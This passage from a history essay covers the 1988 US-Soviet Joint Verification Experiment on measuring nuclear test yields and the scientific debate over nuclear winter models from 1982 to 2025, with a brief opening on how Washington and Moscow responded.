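The Reagan administration had promoted on-site measurement since 1983. The physicist Frederick Lamb writes in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (1988) that when the two governments began low-level talks on testing in the summer of 1986, the Soviets pressed for a complete ban checked by seismology. The Americans wanted on-site measurement added to the existing treaties. In April 1987 the Soviet Union suggested experiments at both countries' test sites, although the White House later described the project as an American initiative.

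On 17 September 1987 the two governments agreed to first negotiate better verification for the 1974 treaty and for the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, which sets the same limit for single blasts used in engineering. Once both treaties were ratified, they would discuss further limits on testing. Formal talks opened in Geneva that November. Senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories came to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, and the two sides decided to compare their methods on real explosions. Reagan and Gorbachev approved the plan at their Washington summit in December.

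Twenty experts from each side visited the other's test site in January 1988. In Nevada, the Soviets toured a CORRTEX trailer and watched workers bundle cable in a demonstration staged for them, according to captions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. Drilling began in March. The formal agreement, 105 single-spaced pages long, came only at the Moscow summit at the end of May.

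The Soviets first proposed that each country explode its own bomb at the other's test site. The visitors would have known from the bomb's design what yield to expect and could have checked both methods against it. Instead, each country supplied the bomb for its own site, and both sides agreed to treat one of the cable measurements, taken in the same hole as the bomb, as the true yield. The experiment therefore had no independent standard and could not have shown that cable measurements in general were wrong.

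### From a crushed cable to a yield

A nuclear explosion turns the bomb and the nearby rock into a bubble of hot gas, which drives a shock wave outward. For the first few tens of meters the pressure is so high that the rock behaves like a fluid, so physicists call methods that measure this stage hydrodynamic. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave.

To use CORRTEX, engineers drill a second hole, called a satellite hole, about ten meters from the bomb's hole and slightly deeper. They lower a cable into it and connect the upper end to a recorder on the surface, which sends an electrical pulse down the cable every 10 to 90 microseconds. Each pulse bounces back from the point where the shock wave has crushed the cable, and the time it takes to return shows how much cable is left. Because the cable is to one side of the bomb, analysts use the Pythagorean theorem to find the distance from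 the bomb to the shock front. If the cable is 10 meters to the side and the shock has crushed 18.5 meters of it above the level of the bomb, the shock front is 21 meters from the bomb.

Analysts then convert distance and time into yield with a formula from the Los Alamos National Laboratory. With the constants that Lamb uses, it simplifies to

R = 6.29 × W^0.175 × t^0.475,

where R is the distance in meters, W is the yield in kilotons and t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds. A shock front 21 meters away after two milliseconds implies a yield of 150 kilotons. At 22 meters, the yield would be 196.

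By this formula, the yield rises with nearly the sixth power of the distance, so a 5% error in distance becomes an error of about 32% in yield. A one-meter error changes the answer by almost 50 kilotons. The electronics are precise enough, since a typical timing error amounts to only about 10 centimeters of cable. Determining the cable's exact position at the bottom of a hole 650 meters deep is harder, so American crews surveyed their holes with lasers or gyroscopes.

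The formula is also only a curve fitted to past explosions, nearly all of them in Nevada. It works because the shock front moves at about the same rate through several kinds of rock for a few milliseconds, and in 1988 physicists did not fully understand why. The front moves quite differently in other rocks. The formula gave about 60% of the true yield for one small test in loose sediment.

Even in suitable rock, the yield estimate depends on which milliseconds of readings the analyst uses. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, cite Piledriver, an American test of 62 kilotons in granite. Averaging all the readings in a 4.5-millisecond window gives 110 kilotons, while a narrower window gives 60. Analysts rely on earlier tests in the same rock to choose the window, but the Americans had never measured a test in Soviet rock.

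The State Department predicted that CORRTEX would measure yields to within a factor of 1.3, an error of roughly 30%, for explosions above 50 kilotons at the main Soviet test site. For Nevada, it claimed an error of 15%. But the prediction for Soviet sites rested on four trials with a cable in a satellite hole. Officials also misleadingly called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement, in contrast to seismology, although both methods infer the yield from the movement of rock.

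The Soviets had their own hydrodynamic methods. One reportedly used a string of switches that the shock front destroyed in turn, which would give the same record of distance against time.

### The two explosions

The agreement required each explosion to have a yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. Each side could place cables in both the hole with the bomb and a satellite hole, and could take readings from five designated seismic stations in each country. On 28 June the two governments exchanged seismic records, geological information and yields for five past tests each.

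In April, an American cargo plane began carrying a 110,000-pound drill rig to Semipalatinsk, and 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment followed in July. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, local people watched in disbelief as one of these aircraft landed, and someone reportedly asked, "Is this war?" A Soviet transport plane delivered the Soviet instruments to the United States in June.

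The American test, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August with several dozen Soviet scientists present. The Soviets reportedly measured it with cables in both holes and with seismometers at nearby and distant stations, including those that the Natural Resources Defense Council had helped set up. Two weeks later the delegations exchanged their data in Geneva.

The Soviet test, Shagan, followed at eight in the morning, Moscow time, on 14 September. JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), a US government collection of translated press reports, includes accounts by Soviet journalists who were there. The bomb lay 642 meters down, with the satellite hole 10 to 15 meters away and the recording trailers a kilometer off. Forty-six American experts took part. Four kilometers from the explosion, the correspondent of *Pravda* felt a blow under his heels as if someone had struck the floor with a sledgehammer.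 Soviet and American experts applauded, then laughed when the operator asked over the loudspeaker whether to try again. The teams planned to exchange raw data at once and start analyzing them together in Geneva a month later. The American delegation put its costs for the whole project at about $25 million, and Soviet costs were an estimated 20 million rubles.

The United States chose not to take its own seismic readings near the Soviet explosion, which Lamb attributes to its strong advocacy of hydrodynamic methods. This was an odd choice for an experiment meant to compare hydrodynamic and seismic methods, because those readings would have been some of the best data on how seismic waves leave Soviet rock.

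### Protecting weapon designs

Chemists can work out an explosion's yield by analyzing its radioactive products, but they can also learn about the bomb's design. Neither government proposed using this method, the most informative one available. Cable measurements reveal much less, though more than distant seismometers. Visitors had to spend about ten weeks watching preparations and examine the outside of the canister that held the bomb. Their cables could also pick up the burst of radio energy from the explosion, which carries information about how the bomb works.

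Engineers designed the instruments to limit these risks. CORRTEX recorders measured the time pulses took to return without recording the more revealing part of the signal. The host could also require visitors to keep their equipment in a metal enclosure that blocked stray signals. A file list in the US National Archives includes, among documents given to the Soviets, an evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device", a memo on intrusiveness and a security briefing. The Americans therefore discussed some of their protective measures with the Soviets. That makes sense for a joint measurement, because a device that hides information can also spoil the data, so both sides need to trust it.

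A more basic conflict remained between secrecy and accuracy. If the bomb sits at one end of a long canister, energy moving toward the other end can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. An accurate estimate therefore requires the visitor to know how the bomb is arranged inside the canister, which may be what the host most wants to hide. Lamb thought the problem was manageable for ordinary weapons but worse for experimental ones that focused their energy in one direction, because those weapons needed larger canisters and more elaborate instruments.

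### What the measurements showed

Neither government published a full set of results. The available figures come from press reports, Soviet announcements and outside seismologists:

| | Kearsarge, Nevada | Shagan, Semipalatinsk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected or announced yield | about 140 kilotons | 100 to 150 kilotons |
| American cable measurements | about 155 and 163 kilotons | close to the seismic estimate |
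| Seismic estimate | about 140 kilotons | 113 kilotons |

The seismic estimate for Shagan is the one by Sykes and Ekstrom described earlier. The Kearsarge figures caused embarrassment because both American cable measurements put an American test over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the story under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". The chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said that the yield was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it.

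A reading of 163 kilotons for a 140-kiloton explosion is well within a factor of 1.3, but it fits less well with the 15% accuracy that officials claimed for Nevada. Lamb calculated that, with that accuracy, a single reading would exceed 160 kilotons only about once in 40 tries, and two readings as high as these would occur about once in 300. The chance of two high readings was probably greater than that, because the two cables measured the same shock wave in the same rock and may have shared an error. The Energy Department reportedly ordered a radiochemical measurement to check the readings.

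The White House remained confident despite these readings. On 14 September, almost a week after the *Washington Post* had reported them, it announced that the experiments had demonstrated "the effectiveness and nonintrusiveness of CORRTEX, our preferred method" (Reagan Library, 1988). TASS presented the same readings as support for seismology. One explosion at each site was too little evidence to settle the matter, and each government kept its original preference.

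Outsiders could not settle the question either, because the United States would not release the data. In *Lawyers Alliance for Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Energy* (Gawthrop 1991), a federal judge considered a request for the documents that the two governments had exchanged. The Energy Department had refused the request, saying the documents were classified. A sworn statement in the case quoted a Soviet deputy foreign minister as saying that his side had suggested publication and the Americans had declined. The case was dismissed after the Soviet Union dissolved.

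In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, including four of the more recent ones that a seismic station in Norway had recorded. Van der Vink and Paine report that the seismic readings for all four agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. The sample is small, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted a test ban. Still, the comparison suggests that calibrated seismology could match the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX.

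### The protocol of 1990

The new verification protocol to the 1974 treaty made room for both methods. Its text, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1974), gave each country rights that depended on the yield its rival planned for a test:

| Planned yield | What the other country could do |
|---|---|
| Above 50 kilotons | Measure the shock wave with cables, take readings at designated seismic stations, or both |
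| Above 35 kilotons | Inspect the site, check the rock and confirm the conditions of the test |

A country could inspect its rival's test above 50 kilotons or measure the shock wave there, but not both. The protocol also made sure that both sides gained experience with measurement. If a country held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, its rival could measure two of that country's largest tests that year.

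The negotiators also found a way around the conflict between accuracy and secrecy. They defined standard arrangements of hole and canister in which cable measurements would be reliable. If a country wanted to use another arrangement, its rival could demand a "reference test" with a standard one. The visitors would measure the reference test's yield with cables, then estimate the other test's yield without cables by comparing the seismic signals from the two explosions.

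On 25 September 1990 the US Senate approved both treaties by 98 votes to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* and, for the companion treaty, the roll call in Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 562* (1990). President Bush signed the instruments of ratification on 8 December, and the treaties came into force on 11 December. The new measurement rights applied only to tests held at least 200 days after that, from the end of June 1991. But the Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, so American scientists never measured a Soviet test under the protocol.

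### How much the experiment caused

The two governments had agreed on better verification followed by ratification in September 1987, eleven months before Kearsarge, so the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's claim that the experiment's success "led to" ratification is too strong. In another statement at the Reagan Library (1988), issued on the day of the test, the White House called ratification a longtime goal and said it hoped to give the Soviets the information they needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX. The 1976 treaty had already established the principle of on-site measurement by allowing hydrodynamic methods for groups of peaceful explosions totaling more than 150 kilotons.

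The experiment more plausibly shaped the terms of the protocol. Before it, the United States was insisting on the right to use CORRTEX on every Soviet test above 50 kilotons, according to the American Association for the Advancement of Science's *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, a talk from October 1988. Igor Palenykh, who led the Soviet delegation, said after the Shagan explosion that seismology must play the leading role but that the two sides would also select acceptable parts of the hydrodynamic method. The protocol then gave the Americans the right they had sought, at the same 50-kiloton threshold. Letting foreigners work beside every large nuclear test is a major concession, and it concerned the method that the Soviets had just tried out.

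Moscow had other reasons to concede, however. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that a wish "not to offend" the Reagan and Bush administrations had come to govern testing policy, because the Soviet leadership wanted agreements on strategic weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. If so, it might have accepted CORRTEX even without the experiment. The experiment would then have mattered mainly because it showed that visits could work without giving away secrets and gave the negotiators tested procedures to write down.

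American claims about Soviet cheating also changed. In June 1988 the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the total evidence had strengthened the finding of likely Soviet violations. In February 1990 the Bush administration's first compliance report dropped that charge and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit. Between the two statements, American analysts received yields for five past Soviet tests and measured a sixth test themselves. A new president had also taken office and relations had improved greatly, so the data were probably one cause among several.

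The original protocol of 1974 required each country, on ratification, to hand over yields and other information for two tests from each geologically distinct testing area. Because the United States did not ratify, the exchange did not take place until June 1988. Earlier ratification could have given Washington similar data much sooner and might have largely prevented the dispute that the experiment helped to resolve.

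Van der Vink and Paine argue, more harshly, that the demand for CORRTEX was a way to put off a complete test ban. CORRTEX needs a hole drilled beside a bomb whose location the other side has announced, so it cannot detect a secret test, and years of negotiating over it did little to prepare for a full ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in September 1988 that some officials regarded these limitations "as virtues" for that reason. Gaffney himself opposed a test ban, so his remark is closer to an admission. The administration also rejected a congressional proposal for twelve seismic stations in the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists lacked data from there. Delay was clearly a motive for some American officials. When the Bush administration sent the treaties to the Senate in 1990, it added that an undefined period of implementation must precede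 any further limits.

The Soviet weapons laboratories may also have welcomed the detour. Van der Vink and Paine speculate that the laboratories saw CORRTEX as a way to divert domestic pressure to end testing. If so, the two groups of scientists shared an interest in continuing to test, which differs from the spirit of cooperation that the experiment's admirers praise.

Participants later emphasized the personal contact between the two sides. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists", rather than the monitoring procedures. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist, recalled an American at Semipalatinsk who had imagined Soviet people quite differently and told him, "I can't imagine how we could start a war with each other." Both accounts appear on a website that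 celebrates cooperation between the laboratories, so they are not a random sample of opinion. Robinson spoke of a new level of trust at the time, but he had reason to say this to the press because he was a negotiator.

The scientists' later work is better evidence. The laboratories worked together for more than 20 years on civilian and defense projects, and veterans of the Soviet team say thousands of scientists took part. The collapse of the Soviet Union gave both governments new reasons to support this work, but the people who carried it out had met through the experiment. Their trust in one another did not lead to the same trust between their governments. Both countries sent official delegations to Nevada for the 25th anniversary in 2013, but neither government said anything on the 30th in 2018. Veterans from the Russian laboratory at Snezhinsk wrote to Siegfried Hecker, who had directed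 Los Alamos during the experiment, to say they hoped the cooperation would resume.

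## The nuclear winter studies, 1982 to 1986

American and Soviet scientists could compare their methods on real explosions in the Kearsarge and Shagan tests. Scientists who studied nuclear winter earlier in the decade could not. They wanted to know what would happen to the climate if a nuclear war set hundreds of cities on fire, but the only precedents were Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the combined yield was less than 40 kilotons. The wars they had in mind involved thousands of megatons, or millions of kilotons. They therefore had to calculate the effects, and every result was a conditional forecast, which describes what would follow if a war happened but not whether one will.

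### From targets to crops

Nuclear explosions start fires with a flash of heat, and the blast starts more by breaking gas lines and shorting electrical circuits. A committee of American scientists estimated the resulting smoke in the National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985). Its main case was a war of 6,500 megatons, about half the world's arsenal at the time. For cities, it assumed that 1,000 megatons would start fires effectively, that each megaton would burn 250 square kilometers, and that each square meter held 40 kilograms of fuel. It also assumed that three-quarters of the fuel would burn and that 2% of what burned would become lasting smoke. Multiplying the five numbers gives 150 million tonnes of smoke. Forest fires add 30 million, for a total of 180 million.

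All of these numbers are uncertain. The Hiroshima bomb burned about 13 square kilometers and the more powerful Nagasaki bomb only about 7, because hills shielded much of Nagasaki.

The world already produces about 200 million tonnes of smoke a year without widespread darkening. Most of that smoke stays within a kilometer of the ground, and rain removes it in less than ten days. Only 5 to 10% of it is soot, the black carbon that absorbs light most strongly, whereas the committee assumed 20% for smoke from a war. Large fires also carry smoke higher. The committee spread the smoke evenly from the ground to nine kilometers and assumed that half the urban smoke would fall straight back as "black rain", a loss already included in the 2% figure. *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, the climate chapter of the same National Academies Press report, gives a lifetime of about 40 days for smoke in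 the upper troposphere. Soot could stay for years in the stratosphere, the dry layer above.

By a rough calculation, 180 million tonnes of smoke spread evenly over half the Northern Hemisphere would let through about 6% of direct sunlight. Each square meter of ground would have about 1.4 grams of smoke above it, and each gram absorbs as much light as an opaque screen of two square meters. The product of these two numbers is the optical depth, about 2.8, and the share of direct sunlight that gets through is e^−2.8. The light falls exponentially because each layer of smoke absorbs the same fraction of the light that reaches it.

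| Smoke (million tonnes) | Grams above each square meter | Optical depth | Direct sunlight that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 49% |
| 90 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 180 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6% |
| 360 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0.4% |

This assumes that the sun is directly overhead and ignores light that the smoke scatters. When the sun is 60 degrees from overhead, its light crosses twice as much smoke, and the 6% falls to about 0.4%.

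Doubling the smoke from 180 million tonnes would make little difference to the temperature, because the ground would already be nearly dark. Cutting the smoke to a quarter of 180 million tonnes would let in half the light. The committee therefore expected the effects on climate to shrink quickly below about 40 to 50 million tonnes. If each of the five numbers in its smoke estimate were 30% too high, the true total would be about 49 million tonnes, which is within that range.

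The ground cools because soot absorbs sunlight about four times as strongly as it absorbs the heat the ground radiates. Sunlight warms the smoke high up, while the ground's heat still escapes to space, which is the reverse of the greenhouse effect. If smoke covered the whole planet and absorbed all the sunlight for long enough, the ground would settle at about −18°C, compared with today's average of about 15°C. A real war would cool most places less, because the oceans hold a great deal of heat and winds carry some of it inland.

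Crop loss is the last step. The committee expected light over much of the northern continents to drop below the minimum for photosynthesis during the first week. A hard frost in the growing season can also destroy a harvest by itself. The number of people who would starve is much less certain. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* calls for field trials of crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions and stresses that the longer-term effects depend on how the food system adapts.

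In the bargaining model's terms, the targets were private information, because each government knew its own war plans and hid them. Most of the rest was shared uncertainty, because neither side had secret information about how a thousand burning cities would behave.

### The first models

Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist in West Germany, and John Birks, a chemist at the University of Colorado, began this work with *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War* (1982). They assumed that a million square kilometers of forest would burn and estimated that smoke from forests and cities could block 50 to 99% of sunlight. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, note that Crutzen and Birks did not try to calculate the cooling but expected famine and disease to afflict nearly all survivors.

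*Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, 1983) gave the first temperature estimates. The group, usually known by its initials, TTAPS, adapted models it had built to study volcanic eruptions. Its one-dimensional climate model tracked light, heat and particles through a single vertical column of air, with no winds and no warmth from the sea. In the main case, a war of 5,000 megatons produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, and land temperatures fell to about −20°C within a month or so. According to Physics Today, the dust from a large war might cool the Northern Hemisphere by about one degree in a year, while the first calculations with soot gave drops of up to 35 degrees. Smoke from a forest fire in western Canada had a similar but milder effect in 1950, when it lowered temperatures in Washington, D.C. by an estimated several degrees.

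The TTAPS group also modeled an attack on cities with 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each, only 100 megatons. The initial cooling was about as great as in the 5,000-megaton case but ended sooner. This result became politically important because it suggested that even a small nuclear war could wreck the climate. But it depended heavily on how much smoke each megaton would produce. With the National Research Council's figures for cities, 100 megatons would produce only about 15 million tonnes of smoke, well below the level at which the ground goes nearly dark. To match the TTAPS result, the warheads would have to burn much more ground per megaton, or much denser fuel.

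Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgi Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Center, produced the first three-dimensional simulation of nuclear winter in *On the Modelling of the Climatic Consequences of the Nuclear War* (1983). A circulation model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Theirs had only two layers of large boxes, each 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude. Their computer was faster than an IBM personal computer but had less memory. Still, their model let ocean temperatures change, while the early American simulations held them fixed.

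The simulation assumed a 10,000-megaton war whose smoke and dust covered the Northern Hemisphere above 12 degrees latitude, with an optical depth of 7 from absorption alone. By day 40, average temperatures at 65 degrees north had fallen by as much as 22 degrees, with drops of more than 40 degrees over some patches of land. The National Research Council's committee considered these results reasonable for that much smoke, but found unrealistic features in the model's climate both before the war and a year after it.

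### Better atmospheres and milder winters

In 1984, Covey, Schneider and Thompson of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) published a more detailed simulation, with nine layers and much smaller boxes. It used roughly the same amount of smoke as the National Research Council's main case. Ten days after a summer war, land between 30 and 60 degrees north had cooled by an average of 26 degrees, compared with 17 after a spring war. *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions* concludes that average cooling over the continents was two to three times smaller in models with winds and oceans than in one-dimensional models. The TTAPS group had expected this. Deep inside the continents, the two kinds of model gave similar extremes.

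The NCAR simulation also simplified the smoke, which stayed where the modelers put it and neither scattered sunlight nor trapped any of the ground's heat. Some of these simplifications exaggerated the cooling, but others understated the danger. When another American model let the smoke move, the sun heated a cloud that had started below four kilometers, and part of it rose to 30 kilometers, too high for rain to wash it out.

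The Pentagon had asked for the National Research Council's study in early 1983. The committee found a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone but would not vouch for any particular figure. Knox (1984) complained in a memo to colleagues at Livermore, *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*, that the report played down uncertainty about the fires' emissions, but was relieved that it was as good as it was. That is fairly strong support from a weapons laboratory where several people doubted the early claims.

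The most international study was ENUWAR (Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War), by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE). SCOPE held workshops in Leningrad and Paris and studied agriculture as well as climate. In its 1985 report, it sought a "middle ground" between minimum and worst-case assumptions. This is a sensible way for rivals to agree on a scenario when neither will reveal its targets, but the quality of a middle value depends on the range from which the experts choose it.

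In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the NCAR group reported milder cooling from a newer model in which winds carried the smoke and rain removed it. They compared the effect of a summer war to a change from summer to autumn, and they no longer thought the early apocalyptic conclusions plausible. Both had worked on the group's 1984 simulation, which had shown more severe cooling. Crops that need a full summer would still fail if temperatures dropped to autumn levels in July.

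### How independent was the Soviet result?

In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan thanked Soviet colleagues for "organizing independent confirmation" of a likely climatic catastrophe. The Soviet physicist Sergei Kapitsa told a forum in Washington that the agreement between different groups made the findings credible. If scientists in rival states had in fact reached the same alarming result independently, each government had an unusually good reason to believe it.

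The most detailed criticism came from Leon Goure, an analyst of Soviet affairs whose work was funded by the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. His *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985) argued that the Soviet modelers had mostly fed Western assumptions into a Western model. Aleksandrov had been the only Soviet scientist at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983, where the TTAPS group first presented its findings to other scientists for review. He later wrote that the meeting had inspired his own work.

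| Part of the Soviet calculation | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Size of the war | An early TTAPS draft |
| Area of burning forest | Crutzen and Birks |
| How much light the smoke and dust would block | TTAPS, misread |
| Model of the atmosphere | An American model published in 1971 |
| The simulation itself, with an ocean that could cool | The Computing Center |

The TTAPS group had published figures for extinction, which counts both the light that particles absorb and the light they scatter. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov misread these as figures for absorption alone, although scattered light can still reach the ground. Goure (1986), in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*, cites an estimate by the Livermore scientist Michael MacCracken that the mistake was equivalent to assuming about 1,000 million tonnes of smoke. In 1985 Stenchikov and an East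 German colleague cut the optical depth from 7 to 2.2 and found milder effects. By the simple exponential formula, this change raises the share of direct sunlight getting through from 0.1% to 11%. Soviet publications and the Soviet contributions to the SCOPE study continued to use the 1983 results.

The Soviet calculation agreed with the American ones despite its large error because, beyond an optical depth of about 2, extra smoke makes little difference to the first weeks of cooling. Almost any model with enough smoke would give a similar answer for that period. The error mainly made the winter last longer. In the Soviet simulation, the optical depth was still above 3 after 100 days. At that pace, the smoke would take about four and a half months to thin from its initial optical depth of 7 to 2.2, where it should have started.

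The agreement therefore supported only the narrow conclusion that enough soot from a war would cool the atmosphere in three-dimensional models as well as in one-dimensional ones. This mattered because critics could reasonably suspect that winds and oceans would prevent most of the cooling. But the agreement added no evidence about how much soot a war would produce, because both groups had relied largely on the same evidence, like people who see the same toss in Aumann's coin example.

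Soviet scientists could have supplied independent data. At a conference in Washington in the fall of 1983, Sagan asked them for the sizes of particles from Soviet atmospheric tests, measurements of smoke from large Soviet fires, and the war scenarios they thought likely. According to Goure, they provided none of these. When he asked Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who later helped bring American seismometers to Kazakhstan, why the Soviets offered no data of their own, Velikhov replied, "we use your data, we just interpret it our way." Secrecy explains part of this, since a realistic scenario would have hinted at Soviet war plans, but it less easily explains the missing data on forest fires.

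The Soviet modelers acknowledged what they borrowed. Their paper credits the American atmospheric model and the Swedish journal in which Crutzen and Birks had published, and Aleksandrov explained that he had used 10,000 megatons because it was the basic scenario in the early TTAPS draft. Nikita Moiseyev, the Computing Center's deputy director, answered doubts by pointing to the agreement with NCAR. That agreement offers some support because the NCAR group used a better model, but the group also started from Western estimates of smoke. Turco, the TTAPS paper's lead author, agreed with critics about the Soviet model's quality, calling it "a primitive rendition of an obsolete US model". Even so, Tarko, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, still maintains in the 2022 article *About the History and Modeling of Nuclear Winter* that Soviet and American scientists obtained their forecasts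 "simultaneously and independently".

Goure's factual case is strong because much of it rests on the Soviet authors' own statements. His conclusion that Soviet scientists had contributed almost nothing is less convincing. In August 1984, Stenchikov presented a simulation in which winds moved the smoke, and Goure acknowledged that it was ahead of similar American work in this respect. In September 1986, Goure suggested that Soviet modeling might have come to an end, but two months later a Soviet journal received *Numerical modeling of nuclear winter* (Ganopol'skii and Stenchikov, 1987), which examined how the upper ocean would cool and the climate recover.

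Soviet scientists did not all agree, either. The August 1984 simulation was part of a meeting in Moscow between 27 Soviet scientists and a small American group, mostly from Livermore. At the meeting, the climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned that small differences in a model's settings could greatly change the results. He also complained of too much duplication and called for independent methods, such as studying past climates and mass extinctions. Goure published a similar criticism nearly a year later.

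The American studies were not very independent of one another. The National Research Council's committee included Birks, Turco and Toon, and it ran its main case through the TTAPS model. The committee could hardly have excluded the few people who understood such a new subject, but including them meant that the studies on both sides relied heavily on the same small group's judgments about fire and smoke.

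Soviet and American modelers supported each other's conclusions about nuclear winter, and some of the sharpest disputes were among Americans. At Geneva in 1959, by contrast, every scientist's technical position had matched his nationality. The nuclear winter modelers held joint meetings, borrowed models and exchanged results, but neither side brought measurements that the other lacked.

### The dispute over lofting

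Research largely stopped after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when scientists began to model wars between India and Pakistan. Scouras and colleagues describe a 2008 study that used newer models to simulate a large war. It found cooling of seven to eight degrees lasting for years, with four degrees remaining after a decade. This cooling is milder than in the first estimates but lasts much longer because the soot reaches the stratosphere in recent models.

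The main dispute now is whether the soot would rise high enough to last. Mills and colleagues had calculated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cool the world by 1.1 degrees in the first year and 1.6 degrees at worst. In 2018 Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos National Laboratory studied the same war with the same climate model and simulated the fires in detail. Much less soot rose high enough to last, and they found no nuclear winter. Robock, Toon and Bardeen replied in 2019 that the simulated fire was not typical of a fire in a densely populated Indian or Pakistani city. They thought Reisner's group had assumed too little fuel and missed the possibility of a firestorm, a mass fire that draws in winds from all sides and drives smoke upward.

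Wagman and colleagues at Livermore then ran their own fire and climate simulations. The effect was larger than the Los Alamos group had found, but it faded sooner than Mills and colleagues had predicted. The Livermore result makes the danger hard to dismiss, but also suggests that the longest predicted winters depend on assumptions about fuel and fire that nobody has properly tested. Los Alamos and Livermore are both weapons laboratories with the same employer, so who employs them cannot explain why their results differ.

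In 2021 Congress asked for a new review, which the National Academies published on 25 June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The review contains no new climate modeling and does not predict the temperature after any particular war. Its committee offered four scenarios for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 detonations. The committee noted that many earlier studies had assumed far larger arsenals than exist today, and thought countries would more plausibly use about half their weapons than all of them.

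The committee found especially large uncertainties in the fires and their emissions, the part of the calculation that the Soviet modelers had copied in 1983. Cities now contain different materials from those that burned in 1945, and nobody knows how well rubble burns. The amount of soot that rain would remove is still "a major unknown". Governments could measure some of this by surveying the fuel in their cities and sampling smoke from large fires, although no experiment can reproduce a thousand such fires at once.

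The National Academies also recommended model comparison projects, in which several groups run their models on the same cases. If every group assumes the same smoke, agreement between their results could give false reassurance, as it did in 1983. The committee therefore wanted researchers to also vary the amount, height and composition of the smoke.

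## How Washington and Moscow responded to nuclear winter

Governments could see from rough estimates of soot that a first strike might endanger the attacker even if nobody fired back, because smoke from the enemy's burning cities could ruin the attacker's own harvest.

Suppose a government expects to gain 10 from a surprise attack but lose 100 if the other side retaliates. If it puts the chance of retaliation at 5%, the attack is worth 10 − 5 = 5, and a reckless leader might order it. Adding a 20% chance of a climatic disaster, with the same loss of 100, lowers the value to −15. Even with no chance of retaliation, the attack would be worth −10, and the government would expect a net loss as long as it put the chance of disaster above 10%. A finding can therefore deter an attack well before scientists are sure of it.

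In the bargaining model of war, a settlement is easier to reach when war would be more destructive, but a government may get the worse bargain if it alone believes war would be that destructive. In the RAND paper *Some policy implications of nuclear winter*, Gertler (1985) therefore stressed the importance of making both superpowers take the danger seriously.

### Sagan's threshold

The best-known policy argument came from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who co-wrote the TTAPS study. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, published in the winter of 1983–84, he estimated that very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads would be enough to set off a nuclear winter. The superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, the kind meant for each other's homelands. By Sagan's count, the United States had passed the threshold around 1953 and the Soviet Union around 1966.

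An attacker trying to destroy the other side's missile silos, bomber bases and command posts would need two or three warheads for each target, or 2,200 to 4,500 in all. Many of these targets were near forests or cities, especially in Europe and Asia. The attack alone would therefore come close to the threshold for nuclear winter and perhaps go well past it. The aggressor might have only "a pyrrhic victory of ten days' duration" before the cold arrived.

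Sagan's remedy was to cut the world's arsenals by more than 90%. A cut of exactly 90% would leave 1,800 warheads, still inside the danger range, and getting down to 500 would take a cut of 97%. Sagan thought that about a thousand could still deter an attack, since governments had publicly treated arsenals of that order as sufficient in the 1950s and 1960s. He also considered several less drastic responses:

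| Proposal | Sagan's objection |
|---|---|
| Keep any attack below the threshold | It would leave much of the victim's force intact and provoke a reply |
| Agree not to target cities | Crews could restore the old coordinates an hour after an inspection |
| Switch to small, accurate warheads that explode underground | They would start few fires, but would be ideal for a first strike |
| Build missile defenses | Even optimists expected 5 to 30% of attacking missiles to get through |
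| Build shelters | Survivors would emerge to ruined farmland, and poorer neutral countries would have little protection |

The objection to missile defense is easy to check. If 5% of 18,000 warheads got through, 900 would explode, which is within Sagan's range.

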